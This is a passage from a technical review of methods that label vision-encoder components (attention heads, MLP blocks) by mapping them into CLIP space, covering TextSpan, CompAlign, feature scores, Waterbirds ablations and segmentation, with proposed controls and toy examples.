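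### The lists of example texts

The score also depends on which texts represent a property. Balasubramanian and colleagues defined eight properties with four to seven texts each, and describe the texts as "chosen arbitrarily". Three of the lists are:

- **Colour:** blue, green, red, yellow, black and white, each followed by the word "color".
- **Location:** "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh".
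- **Shape:** "triangular shape", "rectangular shape", "circular shape" and "octagon".

Every place on the location list is outdoors, so a component that distinguishes kitchens from offices could get a low location score. Yet Gandelsman and colleagues found "cozy home interior" and "urban subway station" among the top texts of a CLIP head they named a location head. One of CLIP's colour heads has purple, pink and orange among its top five texts, but none of these is on the colour list. The listed colours probably span part of the missing ones, but nobody has measured how much.

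An arbitrary list is reasonable for a first demonstration, but another researcher could follow the same method, define location by rooms and streets, and get a different ordering. A researcher could also revise a list until the top components look sensible. The comparison with the reference wouldn't reveal either problem, because the reference uses the same lists. A simple test would be to split each list in half and check whether the two halves give similar orderings.

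### Finding images with a few components

Ordering components by score lets researchers search for images by text using only part of an encoder. To search for "forest", a researcher takes the $k$ components with the highest location scores, adds up their mapped contributions for each image, and ranks the images by the cosine similarity between this sum and the text vector. Adding several components helps when each carries the property only weakly. However, components that write longer vectors have more influence on the sum, even though the score used to select them ignores length.

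Balasubramanian and colleagues sorted DeiT's components by location score, summed them in consecutive groups of three, and retrieved each group's top three ImageNet validation images for "forest" and for "beach". The images became less relevant as the scores fell, but many groups still returned suitable ones, which the researchers take as further support for ranking components rather than naming them.

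The demonstration has no measure of precision, so readers have to judge the images by eye. "Forest" and "beach" are both on the list that produced the ordering, and the maps were trained on the same images. Searching new images for a place that isn't on the list, such as "mountain", would be a harder test. The researchers also search in native space, using a reference image instead of text.

### Heat maps from token-level contributions

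Heat maps show which parts of an image account for a component's match with a text. Each component's map is linear, so its inner product with a text vector $u$ splits over the token-level contributions $c_{i,t}$:

$$u^\top f_i(c_i)=\sum_t u^\top f_i(c_{i,t})$$

To draw a heat map for "spotted pattern", a researcher picks a component with a high pattern score and applies its map into CLIP space to each token's contribution. The inner product of each result with the text vector gives the value at that token's position in the image. If three patches have values of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, the component's total is 0.7, mostly from the first patch. Balasubramanian and colleagues colour positive values red and negative ones blue. In their DeiT examples, the strong regions lie on the parts of the image that the text describes.

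The class token also contributes to the total but has no position in the image. Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing its contribution with the average in CLIP lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 70.22% to 69.37% in the Base model. DeiT may behave differently.

A heat map in the right place is only weak evidence that the label is correct. Each token-level contribution is the token's value multiplied by its attention weight, so a patch with almost no attention contributes almost nothing for any text. If a head attends only to a leopard, its heat maps for "spotted pattern", "beach" and "velvet" will all lie on the leopard, even if the map into CLIP space is wrong. The text affects the sign and relative strength of the heat map's values within the attended region.

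Comparing heat maps for different texts on the same head is more informative than looking at one heat map. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted one description's heat map from another's in CLIP, and the areas that stayed bright matched what the other description mentioned and the subtracted one left out. When they used heat maps to segment objects, they also subtracted the average heat map over all ImageNet class descriptions, which removes whatever a patch contributes regardless of the text. Both corrections apply equally to mapped contributions.

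## Checking what the map adds or distorts

A component whose mapped contributions align with the text "a boat" may not detect boats, even if the mapped vectors closely fit CLIP's. It may instead respond to something that often appears with boats in the images used to fit the map. The map may also lose a property that CLIP represents poorly, or mistranslate component vectors because it was fitted to CLIP's whole-image vectors. These errors need different checks.

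### Words that attach by correlation

Suppose an encoder registers whether a picture shows water but nothing about boats, while CLIP registers both. A researcher fits a map on 100 pictures:

| | Boat | No boat |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 45 | 5 |
| No water | 5 | 45 |

Water and boats correlate at 0.8 in these pictures. Least squares must predict CLIP's "boat" coordinate (1 or 0) from the water reading alone, so it predicts the average of each group, 0.9 with water and 0.1 without. The map therefore reaches an $R^2$ of 0.8² = 0.64 for boats, even though the encoder can't detect them. An empty lake gets a boat score of 0.9, and a boat on a trailer away from water gets 0.1.

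TextSpan can make the error worse. Let CLIP's vectors have two coordinates, water and boat. The mapped output is (1, 0.9) for pictures with water and (0, 0.1) for the rest, which gives these variances:

| Text | Vector | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| "water" | (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| "a boat" | (0, 1) | 0.16 |
| "a boat on the water" | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.41 |

TextSpan selects "a boat on the water", although the accurate label is also on the list.

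New images from the same source wouldn't expose the mistake, because boats and water go together there too and $R^2$ would again be about 0.64. The test has to use images in which boats and water aren't correlated. On 100 pictures with 25 in each cell of the first table, the same map has an $R^2$ of −0.64, which is worse than always guessing the average. Image sets that break such correlations exist for some pairs of properties. Waterbirds, which Balasubramanian and colleagues used in a different experiment, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

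In the closest published experiment, *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise greyscale handwritten digits and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They stitched the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network, with each colour standing for one digit. The digit network alone recognised 99.0% of digits, and the combined network classified 100% of the colour patches correctly, although the patches contained no digits. This worked at every layer where they joined the two. In another test, they replaced the first network's output with random vectors clustered around ten random centres, one per class, and the combination still matched the receiving network's accuracy.

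The stitching layer was trained on class labels, which is easier than regressing onto CLIP's vectors. A regression from colours to the digit network's vectors would send each colour to the average vector of its digit. Accuracy would stay high, but $R^2$ would fall because colour can't predict how one handwritten 7 differs from another. $R^2$ is therefore the stricter measure, though the boat example shows that it can still be fairly high when the encoder lacks the property altogether.

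*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes such results to a failure to account for invariances, the changes to an input that leave a model's output the same. Adding a boat to a picture of a lake would change CLIP's vector but not the water encoder's. A researcher could therefore test the label "a boat" by adding boats to pictures or removing them. If the component's native output doesn't change, the label is wrong, however well the map fits.

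### Properties that CLIP represents poorly

A map can also hide a property that the encoder represents. Suppose one head supplies all of an encoder's information about colour and shape, and its output has a variance of 9 along colour and 1 along shape. CLIP represents both properties too, but its image vectors have a variance of 0.04 along colour and 1 along shape. A map fitted by least squares matches the scale of CLIP's vectors, so it multiplies the colour direction by 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.07 and leaves shape unchanged. The mapped head then has a variance of 0.04 along colour and 1 along shape, and TextSpan would label it a shape head.

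The orthogonality penalty in CompAlign discourages this kind of shrinking. But the map has to drop some directions to fit into CLIP space, and colour could be among them. If the map keeps the colour direction at full length, colour produces a strong signal in CLIP space that may end up close to an unrelated text.

Whether CLIP really lacks something that encoders trained without language have is hard to tell from the standard models, because they also differ in training images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed that difference. They trained a CLIP and a DINO model with the same architecture (ViT-B/16) on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs, and only CLIP received the captions. They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features:

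| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 74.7% | 54.1% |

The captions made little difference to general object recognition but helped a lot with car models and bird species, which people often name in captions. To find out what DINO captures instead, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that had similar embeddings in one model (a cosine similarity above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). In their examples, pairs that were similar only in CLIP showed the same kind of object or the same written text, while pairs that were similar only in DINO shared colours and visual style.

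The evidence for colour and style consists of these example pairs. The paper's two numerical tests cover other properties. For images that each show a different letter or number, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separates the characters better. For simple patterns such as grids, dots and checks, it was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. Liu and colleagues take the second result as support for DINO's sensitivity to visual structure, but the gap of 0.019 is small, and they don't report how much the similarities vary. Average cosine similarities from two different spaces also aren't on a common scale. The claim is plausible, and the colour-patch results of Moayeri and colleagues are consistent with it, but the size of the effect isn't known.

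If a DINO component's label contains no colour word, that is only weak evidence that the component doesn't encode colour. A direct check is to train one linear classifier for colour on the component's native outputs and another on its mapped outputs, using images with human labels. If the first classifier does much better, the map has lost colour information.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, tested for loss in another way. They mapped whole representations into CLIP space, then back to the native space with a second fitted map. Before and after this round trip, they scored how strongly a concept was present, using a linear model trained on the native vectors of images with and without the concept. A score near 1 means the concept is present, and a score near 0 means it is absent.

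| Model | Concept | Before | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | wings | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CLIP | horns | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18 | wings | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | horns | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| VGG19 | wings | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| VGG19 | horns | 0.99 | 0.44 |

The caption describes the images as containing wings but not horns, while the scores suggest the opposite, so the paper may have swapped the two concepts. Canizales and colleagues count the check as passed for CLIP and ResNet-18, although this means accepting changes of up to 65% in a score. VGG19, an older convolutional network, did much worse, with the score for horns falling by more than half and the score for wings rising from almost nothing to a third. Canizales and colleagues suspect the cause is the drop from VGG19's 4,096 dimensions to CLIP's 512. DeiT's drop is much smaller, from 768 to 512.

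Mapping a vision model's features into CLIP space and back can reveal information the first map lost, but not a word it added. In the boat example, the first map turns the water reading into a water coordinate and a false boat coordinate. The map back can recover the water reading exactly from the water coordinate alone, so the encoder passes the test even though the boat label is wrong.

The map from CLIP back to the encoder is still useful by itself. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that stitching is directional, because one representation may contain everything another needs when the reverse is false. A researcher can fit a map that predicts each component's native output from CLIP's image vector. A low $R^2$ means that the component varies in ways that CLIP can't predict linearly, so no CLIP label can describe it fully. In the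 usual direction, from encoder to CLIP, a low $R^2$ for CLIP's "boat" coordinate means that the encoder doesn't represent boats. Correlations can inflate both $R^2$ values, so a low value is more informative than a high one.

### Component vectors are not image vectors

CompAlign's targets are whole-image vectors that share a large common part. In the published loss, each map is a matrix without a constant term, so the matrices can produce this common part only from whatever the components output on every image.

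Suppose a head writes $(5+r,\ s)$, where $r$ is redness and $s$ is roundness, both between −1 and 1. The constant 5 dominates the head's output, so the cosine distance falls if the map turns the first axis towards CLIP's average image vector. The same matrix then maps redness to that direction too. A redder picture seems to move towards the average picture, and TextSpan labels the head with the text closest to that direction. Subtracting each component's average output and CLIP's average vector before fitting would avoid the problem. Moayeri and colleagues avoid it in their single map by including the constant $b$.

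Text vectors also have a common part. Because earlier work found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy two separate cones of the space, Canizales and colleagues subtract the average image vector from the images and the average text vector, taken over about 13,000 words, from the concepts. Without subtracting the text average, a component whose output varies along the common direction of all texts gives every text a high variance. Suppose a relevant text is (0.9, 0.44, 0) and an irrelevant one is (0.9, 0, 0.44), where the first coordinate is the common part. If the component has a variance of 4 along that coordinate, 1 along the second and none along the third, the relevant text gets a variance of 3.43 and the irrelevant one 3.24, so a little noise could reverse their order.

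A linear map that works on the vectors it was built for can fail on slightly different ones. Canizales and colleagues erased a concept from image vectors in CLIP space and then mapped the vectors back. When they mapped back with a pseudoinverse, which reverses the first map as exactly as a matrix can, the score for wheels was 0.93 at the start, 10.6 after they erased wheels, and −0.16 after they erased ears. This is probably because a pseudoinverse enlarges every direction that the first map shrank. A map back fitted on real images gave more sensible scores of 0.92, 0.79 and 0.84 in the same three cases. Erasing one concept changes a vector far less than keeping only one head's contribution, so good results on whole images are weak evidence that a map will work on single heads.

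### How the labels compare with DeiT's own classifier

In the test against DeiT's own class vectors, the match rate is the average share of native names that also appear in the mapped list. It was 0.08 for one unrestricted map, 0.155 for separate maps, and 0.185 for separate maps with the penalty (CompAlign). The cosine distances to CLIP were 0.23, 0.18 and 0.17, respectively. If DeiT's 65 late components all count equally, CompAlign matched about 120 of 650 names, compared with about 100 without the penalty. A different starting point or another sample of images could account for that difference of about 20 names. The gap between one map and separate maps is larger and more likely to be real.

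The earlier baseline of ten names drawn at random, which would match 1% of the time, is probably too low. DeiT's late components are partly redundant, so the same names may come up for many of them. If all the lists drew on the same 100 names, two unrelated lists would share one name in ten on average, more than the single map achieved. Comparing each component's mapped list with a different component's native list would give the right baseline without any new fitting.

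It is just as unclear what a perfect map would score. TextSpan removes each selected direction before choosing the next, so a small difference in the first choice can change the rest of the list. CLIP's text vectors for class names also aren't arranged exactly like DeiT's class vectors, so even a faithful translation might match only a third of the names. Running TextSpan in native space on each half of the images separately would show how many names change because of sampling alone.

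Exact matching also leaves out approximate matches. In the published example, Balasubramanian and colleagues highlight these in a second colour but don't count them in the match rate. The native names for the component in that example all describe furniture, fittings or indoor places, and the looser count below includes any name of that kind.

| Method | Exact matches | Furniture, fittings and indoor places |
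|---|---|---|
| One unrestricted map | 2 | 4 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 2 | 7 |
| CompAlign | 3 | 6 |

The looser count depends on judgement ("bakery" counts as an indoor place, "park bench" does not) and covers only one component. Still, it reverses the ranking of the two versions with separate maps, so the benefit of the penalty may depend on how near misses are counted. CompAlign's three matches are also the last three of the ten native names, so they describe the least important directions if the lists are in order of selection.

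Comparing scores instead of names would avoid most of these problems. For a given component and class, a researcher can compute two scores for each image and correlate them across images. The first is the inner product of the component's native contribution with DeiT's class vector, and the second is the inner product of its mapped contribution with CLIP's text vector for that class. Near-synonyms would then get credit automatically, and one early choice couldn't affect the rest.

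The match rate suggests that labels obtained through CLIP carry some information about a DeiT component's role in separating classes, and that labels from separate maps carry more than labels from a single map. The test can't confirm labels such as "striped pattern" or "blue color", because DeiT has no native vector for them. It also doesn't cover DINO and DINOv2, which have no classifier of their own, though a researcher could train one on their frozen features and repeat the test.

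### Searching for images in native space

Another experiment keeps the map out of the final step. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the feature scores to choose components for a property, and then compared images using only those components' native contributions. They wanted components that respond to the chosen property and little else, so they ranked component $i$ for property $p$ by the smallest gap between its score for $p$ and its score for any other property:

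$$\mathrm{gap}(i,p)=\min_{p'\neq p}\left(s_{i,p}-s_{i,p'}\right)$$

Suppose component A scores 0.60 for pattern, 0.55 for fabric and 0.20 for shape, and component B scores 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. A's pattern score is 0.05 above its next-highest score and B's is 0.30 above, so the method picks B, although A has the higher pattern score. The method then sums the native contributions of the top $k$ components into one vector per image and ranks the images by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the reference picture's.

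With a leopard-print handbag as the reference, the pattern components returned leopards, while the fabric components returned other bags of similar glossy material. With a ball that had a spiral on it, one set of components returned spirals and another returned objects of a similar shape. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the encoders have components specialised for certain properties, and that the alignment didn't create this specialisation.

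The argument is sound for the vectors, because the map can't have added the leopard pattern to contributions that never passed through it. But the map did determine which components were selected, through scores that compare each one with a sum trained to match CLIP, so a sensible result suggests that the selection was good. This is better evidence for the labels than a text search in CLIP space, where the same faulty map could determine both the selection and the match.

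But the results are a handful of examples without a measure of success. The researchers also tuned $k$ separately for each reference image, so that the results were related to the reference but not similar to it in every respect. The chosen $k$ was about 3 for most encoders and 9 for Swin and MaxViT. Leopards and leopard-print bags share colours as well as a pattern, so the example doesn't show whether the components responded to colour or pattern. A fair test would fix $k$ in advance and include random sets of components of the same size. People who didn't know which set was which would then name what the retrieved images have in common with the reference. If they named "pattern" no more often for the pattern components than for random ones, the selection would add nothing.

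### Controls for a set of maps

Five controls would catch most of the errors described so far. Researchers have published versions of some of them for whole representations, but Balasubramanian and colleagues report none of the five for their component maps.

The researcher sets some images aside before fitting the map, then computes the fit, the labels and the feature scores on those held-out images. Moayeri and colleagues did this for the fit of their single maps, using ImageNet's test images. Some of the held-out images should come from a different source, where things that usually appear together, such as boats and water, appear separately.

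Refitting the maps to a second CLIP model shows which labels depend on peculiarities of the first. Moayeri and colleagues fitted their whole-representation maps to eight CLIP models, with different architectures and three sources of training data. They report average fit and accuracy across these models, but not whether the maps produced the same words. Agreement between two targets wouldn't rule out naming by correlation. If a component detects something that often appears with boats, both maps could label it "boat", because both CLIP models represent boats and the maps are fitted on the same images.

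**Shuffled pairs.** The researcher pairs each image's contributions with the CLIP vector of a different image and fits the maps again. Any fit that remains comes from memorisation or from what all CLIP vectors share. With about 8,400 usable coefficients per CLIP coordinate, a full least-squares fit of DeiT's maps to pure noise would reach an $R^2$ of about 8,400 / 50,000 ≈ 0.17 on the fitting images through memorisation alone. For a single map fitted on ImageNet's training split, the $R^2$ would be under 0.001.

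Shuffling has already changed conclusions about whole representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise just because networks are wider or deeper. After they corrected the scores with shuffled pairs, the apparent convergence between models on global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which images are close neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applied 500 shuffles to each of 204 pairs of a language model and a vision transformer, including DINOv2 and CLIP models. Neither study fitted maps for components, but the same procedure would work for them.

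A network with DeiT's architecture and random weights can serve as a baseline. CompAlign would still fit maps to it, and TextSpan would still return ten labels per head. Some of its feature scores would be above zero, because even random weights pass on information about colour and brightness. Only the amount by which the trained encoder's scores exceed these is evidence of what training produced. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) notes that stitching studies usually keep the joining function simple so that it doesn't learn anything itself. The untrained baseline would show how much CompAlign's 66 separate matrices learn anyway.

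**CLIP mapped to CLIP.** This control has a known answer for every component. The researcher fits CompAlign to the contributions of CLIP's own heads and MLP blocks, which are already in CLIP space, with the same model's image vectors as the target. Using the identity matrix for every component gives a loss of zero, so each mapped contribution should equal the original. The average cosine similarity between the two measures the error. It would be 1 for a correct map and 0.5 for the pair of components whose maps rotate by 60 degrees in opposite directions. The researcher can also compare the labels with those that TextSpan gives CLIP's heads directly, using full sentences about colour, texture and place as well as class names. The match rate would help in judging how good 0.185 is for DeiT.

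A harder version of this test maps one CLIP model into another and uses the source model's own text encoder to supply the correct labels. Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps of this kind between four of OpenAI's CLIP models, two ResNets and two vision transformers, but only for whole representations. The leading principal components of these models lined up well, but that doesn't show whether separate maps would assign the right directions to individual heads. Balasubramanian and colleagues decomposed a CLIP model alongside the other five encoders, so they already had the contributions needed to test this.

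## Which findings about CLIP's components hold in other encoders

Gandelsman and colleagues made four main claims about CLIP. They said that the last few attention layers write nearly all of the output, and that many heads in those layers have one recognisable role. They also said that removing the heads for location makes the classifier depend less on backgrounds, and that the contributions of individual patches show where a named object is. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested a version of each claim on the encoders trained without language, and only some of those tests rely on the learned maps into CLIP space.

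### Which layers write the output

The evidence that CLIP's late layers matter most comes from mean ablation, which replaces components with their averages. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first, and ImageNet accuracy barely changed until only the last four were left. Replacing all the MLP blocks at once lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points in the three CLIP models they tested.

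Balasubramanian and colleagues removed both attention layers and MLP blocks, starting from the last layer. CLIP and DINOv2 lost all their accuracy within a few layers, while the four encoders trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT) declined slowly. Removing the last four layers of MaxViT hardly changed its accuracy.

Removing an encoder's early layers shows whether the late ones are sufficient, and removing the late layers shows whether they are necessary. In a hypothetical example, encoder A's four layers add 0, 0, 1 and 5 to the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and encoder B's add 3 each. Without the first two layers, both encoders keep a lead of 6. Without the last two, A's lead is 0 and B's is still 6. CLIP's late layers are both sufficient and necessary, but in the four encoders trained on ImageNet, the last few layers aren't necessary.

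In DeiT, DINO and Swin, accuracy stays above zero when all the components that the decomposition keeps separate are removed. The early layers summed in $c_{\text{init}}$ therefore hold enough information to classify some images. This limits what maps into CLIP space can explain, although the result doesn't involve such a map.

Language can't explain the split, because DINOv2 was trained without text and behaves like CLIP, while DINO, which was also trained without labels, behaves like the supervised encoders. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet training, which they think makes the layers redundant. DINO and DINOv2 are the most informative pair to compare, since both are Base vision transformers trained to match their outputs across different views of an image. But DINOv2 also had a second training objective, about a hundred times as many images, smaller patches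 and a larger model to imitate. Many of its images resembled ImageNet's, so the amount or variety of the data may matter more than its source.

Redundancy is also only one explanation for a slow decline in accuracy. If one layer separated animals from objects, another separated dogs from cats and a third separated the breeds, accuracy would fall gradually as layers were removed, even though no two made the same distinction. This would not easily explain the MaxViT result, where four layers can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. For DeiT, DINO and Swin, a better test would keep one layer at a time and replace the others with their averages. Each layer would classify many images correctly if the layers were redundant, but would do badly if they made different distinctions.

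Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), a different group, support the claim about MLP blocks in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*. They classified ten datasets with seven encoders, setting everything except the attention heads to zero. For the five encoders trained with text, the classifier was the usual set of text vectors. The other two were a Large DINOv2 and a Large vision transformer trained on class labels, and their classifier was a set of prototypes, the average representations of each class's training images.

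Average accuracy fell from 63% to 62% in DINOv2 and rose from 58% to 62% in the label-trained transformer, while the five encoders trained with text lost between 6 and 12 points. So the heads also account for most of the direct effect in DINOv2 and the label-trained transformer, and the MLP blocks may matter even less there than in CLIP. The losses in CLIP are larger than on ImageNet partly because some of the ten datasets are harder for it. On handwritten digits, for example, the Large OpenCLIP model (an open reproduction of CLIP) fell from 54% to 41%. Setting a component to zero is also harsher than replacing it with its average, because it removes the part that is the same for every image.

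### One role per head, or many heads per role

The best-known result about CLIP is that some heads specialise. Gandelsman and colleagues found heads in the Large model whose top texts were all letters of the alphabet, all animals, or all numbers and groups of people. They also reported that not every head specialises, and exceptions are common in their published lists. If we count only heads whose top five texts all share a theme, one of 16 heads qualifies in layer 20, four of 16 in layer 21, and five of the first nine in layer 22. The count depends on judgement (a head with four seasons and "Posed shot" is not counted), but even in CLIP, specialisation is concentrated near the output.

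To study how a role is stored inside a head, Basile and colleagues took the first principal component of each late head in the Large OpenCLIP model and found the texts that best matched it. They compared these with the texts that TextSpan chose for the whole head. For the letters head in layer 22, the two sets were more alike than chance would give by almost five standard deviations. For other heads, the two sets had little in common, and the role seems to be spread over several directions.

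Balasubramanian and colleagues found that roles are spread across components in the other encoders too, and that single components of Swin and MaxViT respond only weakly to any property. Their searches by reference picture used about nine components in those two encoders and about three in the rest.

Part of this difference comes from how many components the decomposition divides each network into, rather than from how the networks work. Nine of Swin's 134 components are 7% of the total, and three of DeiT's 65 are 5%. When a representation is a sum of more terms, each term accounts for less of it. If all terms were independent and of equal size, a component's feature score would be 0.12 in DeiT, 0.09 in Swin and 0.08 in MaxViT. A fairer comparison would use the same share of each encoder's components, or compare the observed scores with these baselines.

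The finding that roles are diffuse also depends on the maps, since the scores behind it come from mapped contributions. Basile and colleagues provide a check without a map. They kept only 5% of an encoder's heads (about 19 of 384 in a Large model), set everything else to zero and classified the ten datasets again. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The "best" heads are those that classified the dataset most accurately by themselves, and identifying them requires labelled images.

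| Encoder | Text in training | Whole encoder | All heads | Best 5% of heads | Random 5% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP Large | yes | 70 | 62 | 73 | 33 |
| CLIP Large | yes | 69 | 61 | 69 | 31 |
| BLIP Large | yes | 59 | 53 | 61 | 28 |
| OpenCLIP Base | yes | 67 | 56 | 65 | 25 |
| CLIP Base | yes | 60 | 48 | 56 | 21 |
| DINOv2 Large | no | 63 | 62 | 61 | 23 |
| ViT Large | no | 58 | 62 | 56 | 32 |

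In all seven encoders, a small set of heads accounts for most of the performance, and random sets do much worse. In each encoder trained with text, the best 5% of heads beat the full set by 8 to 11 points, so the remaining heads were lowering performance. But the best 5% did one point worse than the full set in DINOv2 and six points worse in the label-trained transformer.

Language training may produce more specialised heads, but the difference in classifiers could also explain the results. A prototype is an average of the encoder's own complete representations, so it includes the typical contribution of every head, and removing heads makes an image's representation less similar to it. A text vector comes from a separate encoder, so it does not necessarily reflect the contributions of the weaker heads. Testing the CLIP models with prototypes would show which explanation is right.

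Basile and colleagues also selected heads with the feature score of Balasubramanian and colleagues, using the dataset's classes in place of a property. For DINOv2 and the label-trained transformer, they used the prototypes as class directions, so the score was computed entirely in each model's own space. The selected heads reached 59% in DINOv2 and 52% in the label-trained transformer. Heads selected by a simpler score, the correlation between a head's output and the whole representation without using the classes, reached 58% and 51%.

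This supports using the score to find important heads, since it works without a map and on someone else's data. It is weaker support for the claim that the score finds heads for a particular property. If leaving out the property hardly changes the outcome, the score may mostly favour heads that resemble the whole output. In some cases, though, adding the classes helped. It raised DINOv2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) from 85% to 92%, and BLIP's on photographed house numbers from 25% to 36%.

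Basile and colleagues also compared the shape of head outputs across encoders, again without text. They estimated how many dimensions a head's output fills, using one method that assumes flat subspaces and one that allows curved ones. In all five Large encoders, regardless of training signal, the estimate that allows curvature rose through the first half of the network and then fell, while the flat estimate kept rising. The first principal component explained about half of a head's variance in early layers and about a tenth in late ones. TextSpan usually describes late heads, and it uses straight directions, so a short list of texts can only approximate their curved outputs, in DINOv2 as much as in CLIP.

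Basile and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of each head's output change between ImageNet and 13 other image sets, ranging from drawings to satellite pictures and random noise. Encoders agreed closely on which sets resembled ImageNet (the average correlation between encoders was 0.97). This figure averages over all heads, so it gives little evidence about whether DINOv2 has a counterpart to CLIP's letters head. The heads they describe in words, for seasons, shades of grey and numbers, all belong to the OpenCLIP model.

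### Removing location components

The Waterbirds dataset is the hardest practical test of a label. Its pictures show waterbirds and landbirds, each on water and on land, making four groups. Models tend to use the background as a cue, so they do well on birds in their usual surroundings and badly on the others. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately.

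Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, manually identified the heads that concerned places, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

| CLIP model | Unchanged | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Large | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
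| Huge | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads helped more than removing random heads in every model, though in the Base model a lucky random removal achieved more than half of the gain.

Balasubramanian and colleagues chose components by score instead of marking them by hand, so they needed no labelled birds for this step. They took the ten components whose feature score for location most exceeded their score for birds, and replaced their contributions with averages over Waterbirds. They also rebuilt the dataset without background photographs that already contained birds. The table shows their results in percent. The background gap, calculated here from the four groups' accuracies, is the average accuracy on the two groups with the usual background minus the average on the two with the unusual one.

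| Encoder | Worst group | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 92.0 → 81.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 | 41.4 → 9.1 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 | 16.8 → 2.3 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 | 22.8 → 12.5 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 95.9 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 | 17.8 → 12.9 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 12.8 → 9.5 |
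| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 99.7 | 2.8 → 1.4 |

The worst group and the average over the four groups improved in all six encoders. The easy groups lost at most 4.1 points in DINO and under two points in the other encoders trained without language, but CLIP lost 10.6 points on waterbirds over water and 9.1 on landbirds over land.

A successful intervention should lower accuracy somewhat in the easy groups. Suppose the classifier adds a score for the bird and a score for the background, and answers "waterbird" when the sum is positive. A clear photograph of a duck on land scores 2 for the bird and −3 for the background, so the answer is wrong until the background score is removed. A blurry duck on water might score −0.5 for the bird and 3 for the background, so the answer is right only until the background score is removed. Many of CLIP's correct answers in the easy groups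 may have depended on the background in this way, or some of its ten components may also have carried information about the birds. Testing the same birds on plain backgrounds would distinguish the two explanations, since only the loss of bird information would lower accuracy there.

DINO gives the strongest result among the encoders trained without language, because its background gap almost disappeared with modest side effects. DINOv2 had almost no gap to close. Swin and MaxViT closed only about a quarter of theirs, which fits the finding that their individual components respond weakly. But the intervention was also smaller in these two encoders, since the ten components removed are 15% of those in DINO and only 6% or 7% of those in MaxViT and Swin. Removing 20 or 25 components from the larger encoders would show whether a proportional intervention works as well.

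As in the image searches in native space, the map affects only which components are chosen. If the scores used to choose them were meaningless, the method would amount to removing ten components at random. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report what random removal does, and the CLIP results show that it can help a good deal. It could easily produce gains as large as the 3.7 points in Swin and MaxViT or the 1.1 in DINOv2. It is less likely to explain the gains of 11 points in DINO and 8 in DeiT, but without a random-removal control those aren't conclusive either.

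The paper also doesn't specify whether the waterbird and landbird scores for the five encoders without a text encoder came from mapped text vectors, ImageNet classes or a trained classifier. It calls the method zero-shot. This makes comparisons between encoders risky, because DINOv2's high starting point, for example, may reflect either a representation that separates birds from backgrounds well or a better classifier. Comparing the before and after figures within one encoder is safer, provided the classifier stayed the same.

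Both studies used a CLIP Base model with 16-pixel patches. Choosing components by score raised worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points, and marking them by hand raised it by 11.9, but the datasets differ, so the comparison is loose. A score can pick out components that carry location along with other things, while a person reading lists of texts would probably mark only the obvious cases. That would favour ranking components over naming them, even in CLIP.

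### Finding the object

Gandelsman and colleagues tested how well CLIP's heat maps segment images. For each of 4,276 ImageNet images, they drew the heat map for the image's class name, split it at a threshold into object and background, and compared the result with human annotations. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four of the other encoders.

Both compared the decomposition with two older kinds of heat map. GradCAM weights a layer's activations by how strongly each affects the class score. The method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf traces relevance back through the attention layers, and their code doesn't support Swin or MaxViT. The table shows, as percentages, mean intersection over union (the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover) and, in brackets, the share of pixels classified correctly.

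| Encoder | Decomposition | Chefer, Gur and Wolf | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.5 (75.2) | 47.5 (69.2) | 44.5 (70.3) |
| DeiT | 52.9 (77.2) | 47.9 (73.1) | 46.3 (65.3) |
| DINO | 48.6 (75.8) | 45.4 (73.1) | 43.1 (70.5) |
| Swin | 43.4 (71.4) | not available | 23.6 (59.7) |
| MaxViT | 42.4 (71.6) | not available | 17.1 (47.3) |

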